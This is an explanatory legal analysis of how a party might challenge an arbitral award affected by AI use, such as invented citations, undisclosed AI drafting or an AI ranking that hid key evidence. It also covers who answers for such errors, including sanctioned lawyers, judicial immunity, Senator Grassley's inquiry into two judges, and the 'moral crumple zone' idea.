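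French law gives the clearest support for arguing that a tribunal delegated its decision to AI. Article 1450 requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, but it belongs to the rules on domestic arbitration. In an international case, a party would therefore rely on article 1520, arguing that a tribunal that let AI decide did not keep to its mandate, and cite article 1450 as support. The party would still have to prove that the AI made the decision rather than merely helped.

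The New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign awards, matters when the loser's assets are abroad. If Norwood wins in London and Calder's bank account is in Germany, Calder can ask a German court to refuse enforcement. Calder bears most of the burden of proof, and courts in many countries interpret the public policy ground as narrowly as in Quebec. A court may also refuse to enforce an award that a court at the seat has annulled, though French courts sometimes enforce them.

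### Three ways Calder could lose

If Norwood wins its £300,000 in a London arbitration and Calder suspects that the arbitrator relied on AI, Calder's chances of successfully challenging the award depend heavily on what went wrong.

| What happened | What Calder can see | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The award cites invented cases | The cases are in no database | That real cases might have changed the result |
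| The arbitrator signed an accurate AI draft without disclosing it | Nothing unusual | That AI wrote the draft and the arbitrator did not really decide |
| An AI ranking hid the plant manager's message | At most, that the award does not mention it | That the ranking was the reason, or that the message exists at all |

**Invented citations.** Calder can prove in an afternoon that the citations are fictitious, as Osman did, but it is harder to prove that they affected the award. Suppose the arbitrator cited three fictitious cases for the rule that a contract can require changes to be signed. The UK Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), so an English court could find that the fake cases made no difference. Calder would have a stronger challenge if it showed that it had relied on the manager's promise, and that the fictitious cases led the arbitrator to overlook the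 exception that can protect such a party. In Quebec, Calder could also argue that the arbitrator had not done the job personally, but Sheehan also asked how far the breach had affected the award.

If the arbitrator had an LLM write an accurate draft of the award, checked every finding and authority, agreed with all of it and signed without disclosing the draft, Calder would probably never find out. It might learn of the draft by accident, as the party in *P v Q* learned of the secretary's role from a misdirected email. Even then, it would have to show more than AI use, because an arbitrator who really tests a draft has arguably decided the case.

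An agreement about AI would make this challenge much easier. If both companies had signed a procedural order that banned AI drafting, Calder would only need to prove that the arbitrator broke it, not that the AI made the decision. A breach of guidance that nobody had adopted would carry less weight. To show that the breach had an effect, Calder could argue that it lost the personal judgment of the arbitrator it chose, even if the award is correct. Sheehan's emphasis on the parties' choice supports this argument, but his case involved an award whose authorities were all false. No court in the cases described here has annulled an accurate award because AI drafted it.

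**A skewed ranking** can do more damage to the result than any other fault and leave less evidence. It has two versions, depending on whose software hid the manager's message that the factory floor would not be ready until April.

If Norwood's review software ranked the message below the cut-off, Calder never received it and has nothing to compare with the award. Calder might discover the message years later, from a former employee or in another lawsuit. LaPaglia's lawyers obtained the market-share report only because Valve had to produce it in a separate arbitration. The arbitrator then refused to admit it, which at least gave LaPaglia a specific decision to challenge. Calder would have no such decision to challenge because nobody offered the message as evidence.

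Calder could allege that Norwood won by fraud, which is another ground under section 68. But Mayer Brown notes that English courts demand cogent evidence of deliberate deception. A lawyer who honestly wrote a narrow prompt has not deceived anyone, even if the prompt removed the best evidence in the case.

In the second version, Calder filed the message, but the arbitrator's own tool ranked it eleventh and only the top ten pages reached the LLM. Calder knows the exhibit exists and sees that the award does not mention it. But arbitrators do not have to mention every exhibit, so the arbitrator may have read the message and found it unconvincing. Courts do not usually reconsider how much weight a document deserved.

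Calder's position improves if the award contains a statement that the file disproves, such as "Calder has produced no document showing that the floor was unfinished", or if it entirely omits Calder's defence that the delay caused no loss. Failure to deal with an issue is a listed ground for challenge in England, and Calder can prove it by comparing its submissions with the award, without having to know whether an AI summary caused the omission.

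Without such a statement, Calder has to prove four things: that the arbitrator used a ranking tool, that the tool left out the message, that the arbitrator never found it another way, and that reading it might have changed the result. If a court thought each was 80% likely given the ones before it, all four together would be only 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Courts often consider each element separately, so they may not multiply the probabilities, but the challenge fails if even one element is not proved. In the Quebec case, a search for five references supplied nearly all the proof.

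The evidence for the first three links is in the tool's logs and the arbitrator's files, which the secrecy of deliberations may keep from Calder. The sealed record of AI use described in the previous section would help most here, if the parties had agreed that a court could open it. It would show which pages the LLM received and which exhibits the arbitrator checked.

Calder also has to act early. If the arbitrator announced at the first case conference that software would rank the exhibits, and Calder said nothing, Norwood would argue that Calder had lost its right to object. Calder should instead ask how the ranking works and give the arbitrator a list of exhibits to read in full, with the manager's message near the top. If the award then ignored the message, Calder could at least prove that the arbitrator had been asked to read it.

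## Who answers for an error

If a court annuls an award against Calder, the company gets a second hearing, but the annulment doesn't determine whether anyone must answer for the first one. Lawyers who cite invented cases in their filings now often face fines or suspension. Judges and arbitrators are largely immune from lawsuits, and software companies limit their liability by contract.

### Lawyers and the orders they draft

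A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents. In a concurrence to the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule*, the presiding judge wrote that the signature certifies that every citation and quotation is correct. US federal judges can punish a lawyer under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, use their contempt power or refer the lawyer to the state bar, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

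Blaming the software has not worked as a defence. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer, described testimony from witnesses who did not exist in an appeal he filed for a man convicted of murder. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt (Scarcella, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, 2026). Aarons had uploaded an automatic transcript of the trial to ChatGPT and assumed that it would produce a flawless summary, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report *Адвоката покарали за використання фальшивих свідчень від ChatGPT*. The court held that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible, whether the help came from AI, a law student or another lawyer.

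When several lawyers sign a brief, courts can match the penalty to each one's part in the error. Five lawyers signed a brief with invented material in a Kansas patent case, and the fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026). The lawyer who took responsibility for the errors paid the most and lost his admission to that court, while two co-signers paid $3,000 each, Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports. In an Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers who had filed invented citations but spared their firm, Butler Snow, because it had acted reasonably. She wrote that fabricating legal authority calls for much more than reprimands and modest fines, in a ruling quoted in ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler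 Snow lawyers*.

When a judge signs an order that a lawyer drafted, the lawyer's errors also become the judge's. Deborah Leslie, a Georgia prosecutor, used AI to draft an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, whom a jury had convicted of murder, and the trial judge signed it. At the appeal hearing, the chief justice said the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and five more that did not support it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. Her boss, the district attorney, told WSB-TV that the office had a clear policy against using AI.

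The trial judge had the last chance to catch the invented cases, and a few searches in a legal database would have exposed them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) describes a similar failure in a Georgia divorce, where a judge signed an order that cited two invented cases. The appeals court penalised Diana Lynch, the lawyer who had prepared the order. An appeals court can overturn a judge's order, but it does not normally fine the judge for signing it.

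### Judges and their staff

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for all work they do with AI, recommends that they independently verify everything the AI produces, and cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Bloomberg Government reports that the courts declined to release the text. A party therefore cannot compare a judge's conduct with the full guidance.

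A party who loses because of an AI error cannot normally sue the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge was immune even though he had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. US courts generally extend this immunity to law clerks who help with judicial work. Courts justify it on the grounds that judges might decide cases defensively if losing parties could sue them, and that the loser can appeal instead.

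Federal judges can be disciplined, but only within narrow limits. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge of the circuit can dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. Fellow judges can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. Deliberations are also secret, so a party usually cannot question a judge or clerk about how they reached a decision.

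### Senator Grassley's inquiry

The fullest official accounts of AI errors by US judges came in response to a senator's questions rather than from a disciplinary case. On 6 October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Judge Wingate about the Mississippi restraining order and to Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey about a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix.

Neals refused on 30 June to dismiss the CorMedix lawsuit. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors in his opinion, and Grassley (2025) repeated the list in his letter. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases.

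In his reply, Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both his chambers and the law school. He said the opinion was an early draft, released through "human error" before it had been through the usual review. He withdrew it and in late August filed a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

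Neither Neals nor Wingate told Grassley who had released the draft or whether the judge had read it first. Their letters, dated a day apart, share several nearly identical sentences, including one calling the document "a draft that should have never been docketed". This suggests the judges worked from common wording, which makes the letters less useful as personal explanations.

The two judges responded with different policies. Neals had already banned generative AI for legal research and drafting, but only orally. He put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns, and said he had also strengthened his review process. A written rule should help with newcomers. Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI herself, told Bloomberg Government that students who wrote with AI in law school may arrive in chambers thinking it is fine. But someone could ignore a ban without being detected. Wingate now requires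 a second clerk's review and a printed copy of every cited case. These checks can expose an invented case even if nobody admits to using AI.

Grassley could not discipline either judge. News From The States notes that his letter to Wingate was a general oversight inquiry, not a subpoena. He also asked both judges to restore their original orders to the public docket, and neither agreed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he commended them for acknowledging their mistakes. He later called for formal rules in a Senate speech, summarised in the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

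Both judges told Grassley they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but neither mentioned any penalty for himself. The Fifth Circuit did eventually reassign Wingate's Mississippi case. The inquiry produced explanations the parties had been unable to get, but it is a poor model for regular use. A politician who questions judges about their rulings can threaten their independence, especially when a ruling concerns a law as contested as Mississippi's.

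### The Oklahoma investigation

The Oklahoma state judge whose order cited two non-existent cases made his admission about ChatGPT to the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation. Dechert reported the admission in December 2026 and called the matter a judicial misconduct investigation, but it did not report an outcome.

It may be hard to show that the judge committed misconduct. Under the disciplinary rules of the Oklahoma Supreme Court (2023), a wrong conclusion of law is normally a matter for appeal. It is misconduct only if the judge acted with fraud, a corrupt motive or bad faith, or abused their discretion badly enough to break the code of judicial conduct. The judge could argue that he simply got the law wrong. The stronger case for discipline is that he failed to look up the authorities he cited, which is a lack of diligence even if the order reached the right result.

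Oklahoma's Council on Judicial Complaints investigates complaints against judges and recommends a penalty, but the state's Supreme Court decides. KGOU (2025) reports that in a 2025 case involving a judge's conversation without one side's lawyer present, the court found the council's proposed private reprimand and training too lenient.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court had less difficulty in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves* (2026), where it publicly reprimanded one of the lawyers whom Manasco had removed from the Alabama case. Texas, Tennessee and Alabama had already disciplined him over the same citations.

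### Why lawyers face more sanctions than judges

Part of the difference is that lawyers' errors come to light more often. A worldwide database of AI hallucinations in legal matters held nearly 250 cases by August 2025, but only four involved judicial rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Lawyers' filings far outnumber judges' decisions, so these numbers do not show which group is more careful. The US federal courts do not systematically track official action over AI errors, so they cannot supply a better comparison.

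Judicial independence is the best reason for treating judges differently from lawyers. A government that could fine judges for wrong rulings could also punish them for unwelcome ones. But an invented case does more harm in a judgment than in a brief, because the other side and the judge can still catch it in a brief. A fair compromise would be to discipline judges for skipping basic checks, such as opening the cases they cite, but not for reaching the wrong result.

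### Arbitrators, institutions and vendors

Arbitrators have similar protection from lawsuits. Under section 29 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator is not liable for anything they do in that role unless they act in bad faith. The Quebec arbitrator said he added unchecked citations to a decision he had already made, which would be careless but probably not bad faith. An English court can remove an arbitrator during a case and adjust their fees, but afterwards the main sanction is the loss of future appointments. That sanction depends on other parties hearing about the mistake, and most arbitrations are confidential.

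The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching its AI Arbitrator's mistakes, although the AAA itself designed the tool and sets the deadline for review. Under its ordinary commercial rules, the parties also agree not to hold the association or the arbitrator liable for damages. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects an institution when it appoints an arbitrator but does not mention supplying software, so an English court might not extend that protection to a faulty tool.

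Courts that provide AI tools have a duty to choose them carefully, train users and leave enough time for review. A losing party can rarely enforce this duty directly, because governments usually have their own immunity. The EU AI Act's oversight duties for courts do not apply until December 2027.

Vendors owe most of their duties to their customers. In their standard terms, they usually cap the damages a customer can claim and tell users to verify the output. Calder has even less to rely on because it has no contract with the vendor of the arbitrator's software. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they provide compensation to individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not to companies for lost disputes.

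Courts may become more willing to hold vendors responsible. A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google can be directly liable for false answers in its AI search summaries, RT reported, though Google planned to appeal. Making a vendor pay for an award that an arbitrator reviewed and signed would be a much bigger step. For now, courts and arbitral institutions have more influence through their contracts with vendors, where they can insist on error tests, access to logs and notice whenever the vendor changes the model.

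### Blame without control

These arrangements tend to leave the person who signs with most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens in other automated systems. The nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

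One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but blaming only them hid the decisions of the people who had designed and run the plant.

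Madison Maxwell, a junior prosecutor in Nevada County, California, makes a similar argument about her own errors. She oversaw three of four felony cases in which her office filed documents with AI mistakes. According to CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026), she declared under oath that her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and then refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. It was her first job after law school, and she said she did not know that an LLM could invent cases. Maxwell was defending herself against possible sanctions, so her account is not neutral. But a California appeals court has appointed a judge to consider whether the district attorney should also face sanctions, so the blame could extend beyond the person who filed the documents.

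The case for personal responsibility is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. If lawyers and judges could blame the software, they would have less reason to open a cited case. At Aarons's hearing, Justice Shannon Bacon told him that he had either chosen to stay ignorant of AI's known errors or taken a risk, and that neither was acceptable, 24 Kanal reports.

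Fines alone have not stopped AI errors in court filings. A Manhattan judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over fake cases in 2023, yet three years later a leading Wall Street firm had to apologise for about three dozen AI errors in one filing, according to Southwest Ledger's *State Supreme Court advises caution in use of AI*. Lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, so there might have been even more fake citations without the fines.

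How far Elish's argument excuses the person who signs depends on the error. An arbitrator can look up a cited case in minutes, so not knowing how an LLM works is a weak excuse for citing an invented one. The excuse is stronger when a summary of 3,000 pages leaves out evidence, because the omission is hard to see, as the problem was with the missing gauge. It is also stronger when a draft arrives with too little time to check it. If the Los Angeles court attorneys, who have about four minutes per default judgment, had to approve AI drafts at the same pace, the court should answer for many of the errors they missed, because it set the pace.

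### An invented case and a hidden message

All four parts of accountability are possible if the arbitrator in the oven dispute cites an invented case.

Accountability and due process are much harder to achieve if Norwood's review software discards the plant manager's January message. Suppose Norwood's lawyers followed a search protocol that Calder had approved and found nothing relevant in a random sample of 1,600 discarded messages. The software performed as well as it had in the vendor's tests, and the arbitrator decided correctly on the evidence in the record. A year later the vendor has replaced the model, and nobody has kept the relevance scores.

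| Part of accountability | Invented case in the award | Message hidden by the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person | The arbitrator who signed | Several people made reasonable choices, and none of them decided to exclude the message |
| Explanation | The arbitrator can explain where the case came from and why they did not look it up | Nobody can reconstruct why the message ranked so low |
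| Correction | A court may annul the award if real law might have changed the result | Nobody knows that anything needs correcting |
| Sanction | Possible loss of future appointments | Nobody deserves one |

Punishing Norwood's lawyers or the arbitrator for the lost message would make them a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. But the people who agreed to a protocol aiming for 80% recall accepted in advance that the search could miss one relevant document in five. They can explain why that figure was reasonable, even if they cannot explain what happened to one message. A record of AI use that preserved the scores and the model version might also let an expert work out later why the message ranked below the cut-off.

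An error can be corrected without finding anyone at fault. A US federal court can reopen a judgment within a year if a party finds important new evidence that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered earlier. The UNCITRAL Model Law does not provide for reopening an arbitration award on this ground. Where the law allows, parties who rely on software to rank their documents could agree at the start that the arbitrator may reconsider the award if a decisive document turns up within a year. Under such an agreement, if the manager's message surfaced in that time, Calder could have its second defence heard again without proving that anyone was at fault.
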